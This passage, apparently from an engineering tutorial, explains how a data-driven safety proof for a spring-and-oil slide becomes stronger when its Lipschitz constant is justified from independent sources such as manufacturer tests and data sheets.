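The computed sets contain the plant's state for N steps if the error sets are large enough for every state and input the plant can reach in that time. The allowance for unsampled states uses a Lipschitz constant and a fill distance that are both estimated from the recorded data, and neither estimate is a proven upper bound.

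A conditional claim can be much stronger when the constant has an independent source. Suppose the 21 samples in the barrier example are positions, in metres, of a light slide that a spring pulls through thick oil. An engineer releases the slide from each position and finds each time that, one second later, it is half as far from the centre as when it started. An unconditional claim would be that these measurements prove the slide never moves more than 0.8 m from the centre.

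To justify a constant, the engineer uses the spring and the oil. The slide is light enough to ignore its mass, so its velocity is the spring force divided by the damping. If the force changes by at most 7 N per metre and the damping is at least 10 N·s/m, the velocity has a Lipschitz constant of 0.7 per second. Over one second, the distance between two trajectories can grow by a factor of at most e^0.7 ≈ 2.01, which is below the break-even value of 3. The claim then becomes:

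> If the slide starts within 0.8 m of the centre, it is within 0.8 m at every later one-second measurement. This requires the map from one measurement to the next to have a Lipschitz constant below 3 for starting positions within 1 m of the centre. The constant is at most 2.01 if the spring force changes by no more than 7 N per metre, the damping is at least 10 N·s/m, and no other force acts on the slide. The spring limit comes from the manufacturer's tests, and the damping limit from the oil's data sheet.

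The conditional version also shows that the proof covers only the moments when measurements are taken. A colleague who knows there is a latch at 0.35 m can see that the latch violates the premise about other forces.
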